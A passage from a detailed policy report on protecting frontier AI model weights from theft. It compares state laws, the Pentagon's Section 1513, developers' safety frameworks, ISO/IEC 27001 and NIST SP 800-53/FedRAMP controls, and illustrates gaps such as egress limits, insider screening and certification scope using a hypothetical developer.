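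The first reading is more plausible. California's law has a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others, so its drafters could have written "undeployed" if they had meant that. It would also be odd to protect weights only until the model becomes commercially valuable. The EU code's general commitment avoids this ambiguity because it applies until the weights are publicly downloadable or deleted, although parts of the code's appendix also refer to "unreleased" weights.

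The state laws may not cover early training checkpoints. They define a frontier model as one that was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the hypothetical developer plans to use 2 × 10^26, a checkpoint from the first third of training is below the threshold, and a lawyer could argue that it doesn't contain the weights of a frontier model. The laws would cover late checkpoints on any reading. A mapping should include every checkpoint anyway, because the same storage system is likely to hold both early and late ones.

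The reporting rules have a larger gap. The three states count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the whole 1 TB file and quietly used the model for its own research, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under these laws unless it led to harm that met another part of the definition. When a theft does qualify, California gives the developer 15 days to report it, and New York and Illinois give 72 hours. By then the weights may have been in use for months. A developer that wants thefts reported early has to write this into its own incident plan.

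### The Pentagon's unfinished framework

Section 1513 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI systems that the military acquires. The Secretary must then change the procurement rules to require contractors who develop, deploy, store or host these systems to follow the framework.

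Section 1513 covers model weights, source code and training data. It is also the only one of these laws that clearly covers the details of methods and algorithms.

The provision also requires the framework, as far as feasible, to draw on NIST's SP 800 series, which includes SP 800-53, and to extend the Pentagon's own schemes, such as CMMC. A developer that has already mapped its weight security onto SP 800-53 should therefore be able to reuse much of that work.

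The strictest requirements must protect against highly capable "cyber threat actors" and offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government systems used for purposes such as intelligence and military command. This comes closer than any of the state laws to naming a nation-state attacker. CMMC alone probably won't be enough for that tier, since RAND places even CMMC's top level at SL3. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of added security against any slowdown in AI development, which could lead to weaker requirements.

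Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework itself and required only a progress update, due on June 16, 2026. A Washington Examiner commentary, *Binders won't stop bullets*, notes that this date has passed. A companion provision, summarized in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires a Pentagon policy on AI security and a report on threats and protective measures by August 31, 2026. Section 1513 binds the Pentagon, not its suppliers, until the Pentagon changes its procurement rules or contracts.

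Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, has a different focus. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* describes the order's purpose as accelerating AI-enabled cyber defense, the use of AI to protect systems in general.

### Whom the companies promise to stop

Some companies' safety frameworks are much more specific about attackers than the laws are. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but a large developer that publishes one to comply with the state laws is legally bound to follow it. Companies revise their frameworks often, so a mapping should record the version and date of each promise. The promises in four companies' 2025 versions vary considerably.

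Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated May 2025, contained the most detailed statement. It set out the ASL-3 Security Standard, the security requirements for the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Anthropic activated the standard that month for Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect weights against criminal groups, terrorists, hacktivists (politically motivated hackers), corporate spies, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques.

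Anthropic's standard excluded state programs that specifically target the company, along with roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. This argument is sensible for weapons, because a state with its own weapons scientists may learn little from a chatbot, but it is weaker for theft in general. A state might want the weights to catch up commercially, or might fail to protect its stolen copy from the criminals the standard was meant to keep out.

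The standard also excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, and insiders working for a state. This is easy to miss because employees in general were in scope. If the hypothetical developer adopted the same wording, its promise would cover at most 1,960 employees and exclude its 40 readers. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop an insider who starts with access to sensitive resources. A crosswalk that equated ASL-3 with SL3 because of their similar names would miss this difference.

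A company that excludes an attacker has not promised that its defenses can stop them, though it may still have some that help. Anthropic, for example, also introduced egress limits, which can slow insiders as well as outsiders. The policy listed SP 800-53, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and RAND's report on weights as guidance to follow where appropriate.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its February 2025 version, used RAND's levels. It recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Using RAND's levels lets readers look up which attacker each level is meant to stop and makes it easier to question the choice of level. For example, SL2 is meant to stop a lone professional, whereas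 Anthropic's standard for models with similar weapons risks also covered organized crime.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 listed the kinds of security controls that highly capable models need, such as access management and supply chain security, and called for third-party audits. It did not specify how capable an attacker those controls should stop. The list is easy to map onto SP 800-53 because each item has obvious counterparts there, but the mapping can't show whether the controls are strong enough.

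In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promised to restrict access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. It did not specify which attackers it meant to stop. The commercial condition matters more than the technical one, because it could excuse Meta from a measure that would work but cost too much.

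### The texts side by side

| Text | Binding or voluntary | Asset covered | Standard named | Attacker named | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, as one way to meet the AI Act | Advanced models and their infrastructure, until the weights are public or deleted | RAND's weights report, as an example | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the developer expects | EU AI Office |
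| California SB 53 | Binding | Unreleased weights | None | "Internal or external parties" | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Unreleased weights | None | "Internal or external parties" | Department of Financial Services, attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with the framework duty from January 2028 | Unreleased weights | None | "Internal or external parties" | Independent auditor, attorney general |
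| US defense act, Section 1513 | Binding on the Pentagon, and on contractors once it changes its rules | Weights, code, methods and data of AI systems the Pentagon acquires | NIST SP 800 series, CMMC | Highly capable "cyber threat actors" | Depends on the future framework |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (May 2025) | Voluntary | Weights of models that need ASL-3 | SP 800-53 and others, as guidance | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state programs, but not targeted state attacks or insiders with access to the weights | Anthropic, with independent testing |
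| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Voluntary recommendation | Weights of models with dangerous capabilities | RAND SL2 to SL4 | The attacker class for each RAND level | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Voluntary | Highly capable models | No specific standard | No specific class | OpenAI, with third-party audits |
| Meta (February 2025) | Voluntary | Models with dangerous capabilities | None | None | Meta |

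## Using ISO/IEC 27001

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards. ISO/IEC 27001 is easy to name because several developers already hold a certificate for their commercial products. But the company decides which systems the certificate covers and which attackers to worry about.

### The management cycle

Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard contain its mandatory requirements, and Annex A provides what the security vendor NordLayer calls a "menu of safeguards". The clauses describe a cycle that begins when the hypothetical developer defines the scope, the part of the company that the management system covers. For the risk assessment, managers then set risk criteria, which determine how the company rates the likelihood and consequences of a security failure and how much risk it will accept. The security team then identifies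 the risks, names an owner for each and rates them.

In the next step, risk treatment, the developer decides what to do about each risk that exceeds the acceptable level. It can add safeguards, give up the risky activity, share the risk with someone else or knowingly accept it. Sharing rarely helps with weights, since an insurer can pay for the loss but can't get a stolen copy back. The developer then compares its chosen safeguards with the controls in Annex A to catch any it has overlooked. Finally, it writes a statement of applicability, which lists the safeguards it considers necessary, the reasons for each, whether each is in operation, and the reasons for leaving out any Annex A control.

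Once the safeguards are in place, the company runs internal audits to check that staff follow its rules and that the rules meet the standard. Senior managers consider the findings in a management review and decide what to change. An outside certification body also audits the system. Certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to Salesforce's *ISO 27001*.

Annex A of the 2022 edition has 93 controls in four themes. Secureframe, a compliance software vendor, counts 37 organizational, 8 people, 14 physical and 34 technological controls. The 2013 edition had 114 controls. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* explains that the new edition merged 56 old controls into 24 and added 11. ISMS.online, another vendor, lists data leakage prevention and secure coding among the additions.

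A developer can also add controls from outside Annex A to its statement of applicability. If Annex A lacks a control that the weights need, such as two-person approval of exports, the developer can take it from SP 800-53 and list it in the statement. Its auditors will then treat that control like any other listed there.

### Six lines of a statement of applicability

The table shows how six lines might look for the hypothetical developer, which has chosen to defend its final weights and late checkpoints against OC4.

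| Annex A control | What it asks for | What the weights need | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9, inventory of assets | A list of information and related assets, with owners | An entry for every copy of the weights and every key | Unset value |
| 5.18, access rights | Granting, reviewing and removing access under the company's own rules | Few readers, frequent reviews, and two people's approval for each export | Unset value for reviews, missing requirement for approval |
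| 6.1, screening | Background checks before and during employment, in proportion to the risk | Deeper checks on the 40 readers and on anyone who can give others access | Unset value and missing test |
| 8.12, data leakage prevention | Preventive measures on systems that handle sensitive information | An egress limit on every site that holds weights | Missing requirement |
| 5.19 to 5.23, suppliers and cloud services | Agreed security terms, and a process for choosing, using and leaving cloud services | Terms on who can reach the machines and who holds the keys | Unset value |
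| 8.25 and 8.28, secure development and coding | Rules for building software securely | Protected serving code, and a check that servers load the right weights | Unset value for code, missing requirement for the check |

**Asset inventory.** Any careful inventory would include the model weights, but control 5.9 doesn't specify whether to list them under one entry for "model storage" or give each copy its own entry. A developer that trains for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every hour creates 2,160 checkpoints, which is too many to track by hand. The storage system should therefore add an entry whenever it creates a copy and close the entry when it deletes the copy.

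**Access rights.** A yearly review satisfies control 5.18 if the company's own rules call for a yearly review. An engineer who moves to another team in January could keep access to the weights until December. The EU code of practice sets a maximum of six months between reviews. The developer might review its 40 readers' access monthly, since such a short list takes little work to check. It has to add two-person approval separately.

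RAND's experts gave an OC4 attacker a 40 to 60 percent chance of getting an agent hired at an average technology company. A background check can uncover a false degree or a criminal record, and control 6.1 (screening) lets the developer check its 40 readers more thoroughly than its other staff. An auditor can confirm that the checks took place, but has no procedure for showing that they would expose a trained agent with a genuine career.

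A competent security manager who had never thought about model weights would probably meet ISO/IEC 27001's data leakage prevention control by buying software that scans emails and uploads for customer records. Such software could easily miss an encrypted fragment of a weight file. The developer therefore needs to set its own egress limit and choose the number carefully. If it capped egress from its inference sites at 10 percent above their normal 1 TB a day, a thief could use the spare 100 GB a day to take a 1 TB weight file in 10 days.

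**Suppliers and cloud services.** A cloud provider's certificate can supply some of the evidence a developer needs about the provider's security. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for Microsoft covers the development, operations and infrastructure of its Azure cloud. A developer that trains on Azure can use it as evidence of how Microsoft runs the service. The developer still has to manage its own accounts and keys, and to ask Microsoft which attackers the service's security measures are meant to stop.

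The secure coding rules in Annex A apply to the program that loads and serves the weights. But a training run produces the weights, so nobody writes or reviews them as code. Annex A has no control specifically for checking that the file on an inference server is the one that training produced. NIST's SP 800-218A covers this problem in more detail.

### What the certificate covers

The certification scopes that developers publish mostly follow the products they sell. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes a certificate for the management system behind its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, also lists ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers and the coding assistant Codex as in scope.

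Neither page mentions a training cluster. The inference servers behind the listed products are presumably in the certificate's scope, since the products would be hard to certify without them. Judging from the product list, the training systems may well be out of scope. OpenAI's statement of applicability, which the portal lists among its documents, could bring in systems that training and inference share, such as staff logins. Consumer ChatGPT is also not on the product list. If it runs on separate servers, some copies of the same weights could be out of scope too.

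EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024) for Google lists more than 100 data centers, along with offices around the world, and puts all 93 Annex A controls in scope. But it is "limited to Enterprise Customers" and to "selected production infrastructure" at those locations, so a training cluster could be in a listed building and still be out of scope. This certificate expired in May 2024, and EY CertifyPoint (2025) refers to another Google certificate that runs until May 2027.

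Google Cloud also publishes a list of services in scope, last modified in July 2026. It includes the Gemini app, generative AI on the Vertex AI platform, and Compute Engine, which rents out computing power. It has no entry for training Google's own models. If Google trains those models on listed services, parts of the training infrastructure would be covered.

Other developers publish less. Anthropic lists ISO 27001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and sends readers to its trust portal for the documents. Mistral states that it complies with the standard and offers its reports on request. xAI's *Security* names only SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service provider's controls, and refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to its trust center for other certifications, so xAI may hold an ISO certificate that it doesn't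 advertise.

A developer's most relevant safeguards may not appear on its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In its Transparency Hub, a public account of its safety practices, Anthropic (2025) reports that it protects its models with two-party controls and access checks for each user. It describes these safeguards as part of its security during model testing, not as requirements of its ISO certificate. A customer who saw only the certificate would not learn about them.

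The hypothetical developer should include every system inside its authorization boundary in the certificate's scope and name the training site in the scope statement.

### Which attackers the company counts

Even with the right scope, a developer can leave out state attackers through its risk criteria. Suppose the hypothetical developer rates likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and accepts any risk that scores below 10. It rates the consequences of losing its final weights to theft at 5. If the security team rates the likelihood of an OC4 operation at 1, because it knows of no such attack on the company, the risk scores 5 and the developer can accept it. If the team rates the likelihood at 4, because leading states can run many such operations a year, the risk scores 20 and the developer has to act.

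Both versions could lead to a certificate. The standard requires risk assessments to produce consistent and valid results, so an auditor can object if the company applies its own scale carelessly. The auditor would find it much harder to object to a low likelihood rating that the team has explained and a manager has approved, because there is little public data on how often states try to steal weights.

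Some parts of the standard do make state attackers harder to ignore. Control 5.7 requires companies to collect and analyze information about threats, and the clauses require them to consider what regulators, customers and other interested parties expect. If the developer has signed the EU code and named OC4 in its Security Goal, an auditor could reasonably ask why its risk assessment treats a state operation as negligible. The simplest solution is for the developer to name the attacker in its risk criteria, for example by requiring treatment of any route by which an OC4 operation could plausibly obtain the final weights. The company then can't accept such a risk just because someone scored it low.

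### The AI standards beside it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies ISO/IEC 27001's management-system approach to AI. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) lists bias, fairness, transparency, privacy and security among organizations' concerns, so theft is only a small part of what the standard covers. Anthropic's (2025) announcement of its own certificate describes policies for ethical, secure and accountable development, testing and monitoring, transparency towards users, and clear responsibilities, but doesn't mention weights.

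The main benefit of ISO/IEC 42001 for weight security may be its scope. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the company's ISO/IEC 42001 system covers its consumer and business products and its models, as both a producer and provider of AI. That is considerably broader than the product list for ISO/IEC 27001. It brings the people who build the models into a management system and gives them responsibilities that a security team can extend to checkpoints and training clusters. But a company can manage a model responsibly in every respect that Anthropic lists and still protect its weights poorly, so a mapping shouldn't count an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that any particular attacker would fail.

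ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to the subject because it gives guidance on security threats specific to AI systems. It can help with a risk assessment but does not set requirements as ISO/IEC 27001 does. The Serbian standards body ISS gives its publication date as October 14, 2026 in the catalogue entry *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). The consultancy IsecT says in *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including model stealing and the poisoning of training data, with about a page on each. An annex maps the attacks to stages of an AI system's life and to the assets they affect, which could help the hypothetical developer check its inventory.

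A page can describe a threat and suggest some defenses, but it can't replace RAND's detailed lists for each class of attacker. IsecT also criticizes the standard for largely disregarding insiders, which is a serious omission for a developer with 40 people who can read the weights.

### Whether to start here

The best reason to start with ISO/IEC 27001 is that it involves senior managers. An egress limit may slow down researchers, and moving weights off their machines certainly will. A security team can rarely impose such measures alone. The management review brings the decision to people who can approve them, and if they refuse, the risk assessment records who accepted the risk.

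A developer with many suppliers can also ask cloud partners in any country for the same certificate, then read its scope and the statement of applicability. Because ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard, customers outside the United States may find it more familiar than SP 800-53 or FedRAMP. A developer that already has a certificate for its products can extend the existing management system to its training site, with the same audits and reviews.

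The argument against relying on ISO/IEC 27001 is that it sets no minimum strength, so a developer that plans only for OC2 and one that plans for OC4 can hold identical certificates. EY CertifyPoint says its own document is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified company, partly because auditors look only at samples.

That is a good reason to supplement ISO/IEC 27001 rather than avoid it. The hypothetical developer can use the standard to run its security program and take the demanding controls from elsewhere. SP 800-53 is the obvious source, since its controls are far more detailed than the 93 in Annex A.

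## Using NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP

SP 800-53 has a control for almost every kind of safeguard that model weights need. But NIST's ready-made baselines leave out many of these controls, and the controls rarely specify how strict a safeguard must be. FedRAMP adds independent testing, but it focuses on systems that handle federal data, which may not include the cluster where a developer trains its models.

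### How a control is built

An SP 800-53 control consists of a requirement, a discussion that explains it, and often a set of enhancements. SC-7, "Boundary Protection", requires an organization to monitor and control traffic at its system's external connections and at key internal ones. The organization must also put publicly accessible components on separate subnetworks and connect to outside networks only through managed interfaces such as firewalls.

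SC-7 has 26 enhancements in force, of which SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", is the most relevant to weight theft. It requires the organization to "prevent the exfiltration of information" and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency the organization chooses. That frequency is the enhancement's only organization-defined parameter.

The discussion suggests that an organization compare its outgoing traffic with the volume and type it expects, and monitor for steganography (data hidden inside innocent-looking files) and beaconing (regular signals that planted software sends to its controller). NIST also suggests penetration tests, data leakage prevention tools, and disconnecting external interfaces except when someone explicitly needs them. These suggestions include most of the network defenses a security team would use against weight theft, but they don't include a limit on how much data may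 leave.

Read literally, SC-7(10) permits no exfiltration, but nobody can guarantee that for a service that sends out responses all day. An assessor can therefore realistically judge only whether the organization has sensible measures and runs its tests. A developer that caps its training site's outgoing data at 10 GB a day could pass, and so could one that only scans emails for confidential documents.

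SP 800-53 therefore leaves the value of the egress limit unset, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 has no requirement for a limit. SC-7(10) has no blank for the number, but an organization can add it under SP 800-53B, the companion volume on baselines. SP 800-53B allows more detailed specifications for a control that is too abstract to implement as written. NIST cautions that these additions must not change the control's intent or original wording.

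The hypothetical developer, with its 1 TB weight file, might complete SC-7(10) as follows.

| Item | The developer's entry |
|---|---|
| Information covered | Final weights, checkpoints and encryption keys |
| Limit on outgoing data | 10 GB a day from the training site, and a separate limit for each inference site |
| Test frequency (the official blank) | Every month, and after any change to the network or the serving software |
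| Test method | Testers try to move a 1 TB dummy file out through every connection |

A yearly test would also satisfy SC-7(10), but a thief who found a weakness just after one test could have most of a year to use it.

Other SC-7 enhancements make the limit harder to evade. SC-7(5) blocks all traffic that the organization hasn't specifically allowed. SC-7(15) sends administrators' network access through a dedicated interface, where the developer can control and record it. SC-7(18) requires the system to stay secure if a boundary device fails, so outgoing traffic should stop if the machine that counts it crashes.

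NIST issued the current version of SP 800-53, Release 5.2.0, on August 27, 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, its three additions are logging syntax, root cause analysis and design for cyber resiliency. NIST also revised SI-7(12), which covers software integrity, and expanded the discussion of several controls. The release mainly concerns how organizations develop, test and update software. NIST's list of changes doesn't include SC-7, and NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* confirms that the baselines stayed the same. A developer that mapped weight theft onto the previous release therefore has little to redo.

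### Tailoring a baseline

The hypothetical developer's system is rated high-impact, so it starts from NIST's high baseline, which has 370 controls and enhancements according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. The low baseline has 149, according to the same site, and the moderate baseline has 287, according to Secureframe.

NIST describes all three baselines, including the 370-item high baseline, as starting points and lists conditions that they do not address. These include insider threats and advanced persistent threats, the latter being the attackers that SP 800-172 addresses. NIST says that an organization facing either will likely need additional controls. The hypothetical developer faces both, given its 40 readers and its OC4 attacker, so by NIST's account even the high baseline probably isn't enough.

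The baselines contain some protection against insiders. Even the low baseline includes AT-2(2), which requires training staff to recognize insider threats, but no baseline includes AT-2(5), the equivalent training on advanced persistent threats.

NIST calls adapting a baseline "tailoring." An organization first identifies common controls, which one of its own units or an outside provider operates for several systems. The hypothetical developer could inherit guards, cameras and door locks from the cloud partner that owns its data center. NIST expects the system's owner to decide whether inherited controls give enough protection for the risk. The partner may have planned its guards to stop burglars, but an OC4 operation can include specialists in physical break-ins.

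**Removing controls.** The next step is to remove controls that don't fit the system. A system's overall rating can be higher than its need for availability, so NIST lets organizations relax some controls that support only availability. The hypothetical developer rated the impact of an outage as moderate, so it could drop CP-9(5), which sends backups to an alternate storage site and is in the high baseline but not the moderate one. This would save money and, more importantly, remove a copy of the weights that an attacker could steal. The developer would still need a backup, but could keep it somewhere it guards as closely as the original.

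**Substituting controls.** An organization that can't implement a baseline control may use a compensating control that gives comparable protection. NIST suggests that a small organization might replace separation of duties with more frequent audits, extra training or stronger screening. That can work for payments, where money from a fraudulent transfer may be recoverable, but an audit that finds an unauthorized copy of the weights usually comes too late. A small research team should therefore keep a second approver for weight exports even if it has trouble separating other duties.

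The developer then fills in the baseline's parameters and adds other controls from the catalogue. For example, it could include SC-12(6), which requires an organization to keep physical control of its encryption keys when an outside provider stores the encrypted data. A cloud partner's employee who copied the developer's stored checkpoints would then lack the key to decrypt them.

NIST requires organizations to account for every baseline control, record why they left any out, and have a responsible official approve the reasons. A private developer that uses SP 800-53 voluntarily has no federal official to give this approval. It should give the job to someone who doesn't manage the research schedule, because the strictest controls are likely to slow research down.

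### The controls that baselines leave out

The table shows eight controls that matter for weights, and whether they appear in NIST's baselines and in FedRAMP's Rev5 High baseline.

| Control | What it requires | NIST moderate | NIST high | FedRAMP High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Stop unauthorized transfers and run tests | No | No | Yes |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two people approve chosen actions | No | No | No |
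| CM-7(5), authorized software | Only programs on an approved list can run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SC-32, system partitioning | Keep chosen components in separate physical or logical domains | No | No | No |
| SC-49, hardware-enforced separation | Use hardware to separate domains and enforce rules between them | No | No | No |
| SI-7(15), code authentication | Check cryptographically that chosen software is genuine before installing it | No | Yes | Yes |
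| PE-19(1), national emissions policies | Limit leaking signals, such as radio emissions, in line with national policy | No | No | No |
| PM-12, insider threat program | Run a program with a team drawn from several disciplines | Outside the baselines | Outside the baselines | No |

NIST applies program management controls, including PM-12, to the whole organization rather than to a particular system, so an assessor who examines only the inference service may never look at PM-12.

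Only CM-7(5) appears in both NIST baselines. It is useful to almost any organization because a list of approved programs blocks ordinary malware as well as a spy's tools. The high baseline adds SI-7(15), which can protect the software that loads and serves the weights. The remaining controls deal mainly with people who already have access or with attackers who can get past normal defenses. Their absence from the baselines is consistent with NIST's stated assumptions.

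NIST's high baseline adds penetration testing (CA-8), monitoring of accounts for unusual use (AC-2(12)) and control of encrypted traffic (AC-4(4)). No baseline includes red team exercises that imitate a real attacker (CA-8(2)), a ban on unauthorized hardware (CM-7(9)) or a second approver for moving or deleting audit logs (AU-9(5)). The high baseline has no dual authorization requirement to prevent a single administrator from exporting weights and then deleting the record.

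FedRAMP High goes further than NIST on exfiltration. Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)* and ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* both reproduce SC-7(10) as part of the FedRAMP High baseline. Neither copy specifies a test frequency, so a cloud provider with FedRAMP High must test for exfiltration but chooses how often.

Most of these gaps are unset values, since SP 800-53 contains the control but leaves the developer to select it and fill in the specifics. Some of these controls are much harder to implement than others. A developer can probably enforce AC-3(2) by changing its storage and key management software, while SC-49 may require different equipment. PE-19(1) could be a missing means for a private company, because it refers to national policies on emissions, some of which are classified.

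A crosswalk should have separate columns for whether SP 800-53 contains a control, whether the chosen baseline includes it, and what values the developer has set for its parameters. If it has only the first column, almost every row will look complete.

### What FedRAMP certifies

A FedRAMP Certification applies to a particular cloud service, not to the company as a whole or to an AI model wherever it runs. The provider has to define the authorization boundary. FedRAMP's scope covers the systems likely to handle a federal agency's data or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

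An independent assessor, traditionally called a third-party assessment organization (3PAO) by FedRAMP, then examines the service and tests its controls. Under the 2026 rules, the provider supplies a Security Decision Record instead of a system security plan. FedRAMP explains that certification should rest on the outcomes of a provider's decisions rather than its plans.

FedRAMP is more demanding than ISO/IEC 27001 in some respects. An agency can see how a provider has implemented specific controls, and the provider has to keep reporting after certification. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that providers must submit quarterly reports and give notice of some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes.

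FedRAMP removed most of its parameter values because it wants providers to compete on quality instead of choosing the maximum it allowed. Competition may help where customers care about a setting and can compare it between providers. It is less likely to help protect model weights, because a federal agency mainly wants to keep its own documents confidential and may not pay more for a provider that tests monthly whether someone could steal the model.

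FedRAMP's encryption rule has a similar limit. FedRAMP expects encryption that meets the FIPS 140 standard only for sensitive data, and it no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive. Providers document where they use this encryption so that agencies can judge whether it meets their needs. The weights belong to the developer, so a provider could meet an agency's needs for the agency's own data without showing that every copy of the weights has equivalent protection.

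FedRAMP also replaced lists of planned repairs with lists of "Accepted Weaknesses", reasoning that providers mostly used the old lists to accept weaknesses for long periods. The hypothetical developer could keep a similar list for its weights. If researchers still keep checkpoints on a poorly protected server, listing that weakness and naming the manager who accepted the risk is more honest than repeatedly postponing the repair date.

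### The Rev5 and 20x routes

In late 2026 a cloud provider can still choose between Rev5 and 20x, but not for much longer. FedRAMP has also replaced the Low, Moderate and High labels with Certification Classes A to D, each more demanding than the one before. FedRAMP (2026) presents the classes as a way for providers to increase their investment and assurance as agency interest grows.

| Date | Change |
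|---|---|
| August 3, 2026 | 20x applications open for Class A |
| August 10, 2026 | Some providers can apply for Rev5 Class B or C without an agency sponsor |
| August 31, 2026 | 20x applications open for Classes B and C |
| January 1, 2027 | The 2026 rules become mandatory, with some exceptions |
| June 11, 2027 | Applications for new Rev5 certifications end |
| December 31, 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications remain active until at least this date |

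Most of these dates come from FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*. The last one is easy to misread. FedRAMP promises to keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least December 31, 2028, unless it receives other instructions, but Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* says that FedRAMP plans to end them by that date.

FedRAMP's schedule gives no opening date for 20x applications in Class D, the most demanding class. The temporary Rev5 route without an agency sponsor doesn't cover Class D. A developer that wants Class D therefore appears to need a sponsor and the Rev5 route for now, and has until June 2027 to apply. New applicants could then have no route to Class D unless FedRAMP opens 20x to it before that date.

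For weight security, the choice of FedRAMP route matters less than which systems are inside the authorization boundary. 20x's emphasis on measurable evidence could be useful, because a developer could supply automated readings showing whether an egress limit is working. But those readings are informative only for systems inside the boundary.

### Why the training cluster may be outside

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service illustrates the problem. In 2024 Microsoft added the service, which runs OpenAI's models, to the FedRAMP High authorization of Azure Government, its separate cloud for US government customers. When an agency sends a prompt, servers in that cloud process it and return a response. The authorization has to cover those servers, the accounts that can control them and the storage that holds the agency's data.

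The same access rules, monitoring and physical security also protect the working copies of the weights on the servers. But OpenAI trained the models on other systems before they reached Azure Government. No agency's prompts need to pass through the training cluster or the storage that holds the master copy of the weights, so an assessor who follows the federal data has little reason to examine either.

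One could argue that the training cluster belongs inside the authorization boundary because it affects the integrity of federal data. An attacker who altered the weights during training could make the model give an agency wrong answers. An assessor might address that risk by checking the process that brings models into the government cloud. That check could catch a model file altered after training, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying the original.

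Suppose the hypothetical developer obtains a FedRAMP Certification for a government version of its model at one inference site. An OC4 attacker then steals the final weights from the training site without touching any federal data. The developer has lost its most valuable asset, but its certification could remain valid because the certified service may have worked as promised.

The Defense Department has a separate scale for cloud services, and its highest level, Impact Level 6, covers information classified up to Secret. A cloud at this level runs on dedicated infrastructure, connects to the department's classified network instead of the internet, and relies on staff with security clearances. A model copy in such a cloud is much harder to steal than one on an ordinary commercial server. But Impact Level 6 doesn't protect the developer's master weights unless they are in the same environment.

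FedRAMP can still help with weight security. A developer that has gone through certification already has trained staff, evidence and a relationship with an assessor. It can apply the same controls to its training site and ask the assessor to test them under a separate contract. It should call the result an independent assessment rather than a FedRAMP Certification, which would still cover only the government service.

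### NIST's overlays for AI

In 2025, NIST began a project to write overlays for AI, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The project was renamed COSIS on October 20, 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An executive order of September 29 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST hasn't changed its earlier documents, so readers will find both names.

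The project has five proposed use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data
- using a single AI agent, a system that acts with limited human supervision
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The last use case is the most relevant to frontier weights. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes to map SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and to NIST's draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, if resources allow. NIST has reserved a separate volume for developers, NISTIR 8605C, but the project page, updated on October 20, 2026, has no draft of it.

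The most detailed text on the project page is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of the introductory and predictive AI volumes by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. The page doesn't list either as a public draft, so the work appears to be behind schedule. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027.

The outline assumes that an organization has rated its AI system moderate-impact and has already implemented NIST's moderate baseline. That seems reasonable for the outline's two examples, software that predicts when equipment will fail and software that screens job applicants. The moderate baseline would be a poor starting point for frontier weights, because an overlay would first have to add the 83 items that separate it from the high baseline, and then the controls missing from both. NIST has said it will revisit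 the assumption and has asked reviewers for alternatives.

The outline's treatment of SC-7(10) also shows how much a volume for developers would have to change. NIST applies the control to deployment and maintenance but not to training, because it assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during training and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it. That assumption doesn't hold for a frontier developer's late checkpoints. The outline also focuses more on attackers who extract information by querying a model than on those who copy its weights. It doesn't set a test frequency, leaving that to depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

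Only one of the outline's 11 worked examples, for vulnerability scanning (RA-5), proposes a parameter value. NIST recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment", so organizations still have to set the interval themselves. These examples are illustrations in an early outline, and the finished overlays may be more specific. Of the eight controls in the table above, only SC-7(10) and SC-32 are on the outline's lists, although the outline assumes CM-7(5) as part of the moderate baseline.

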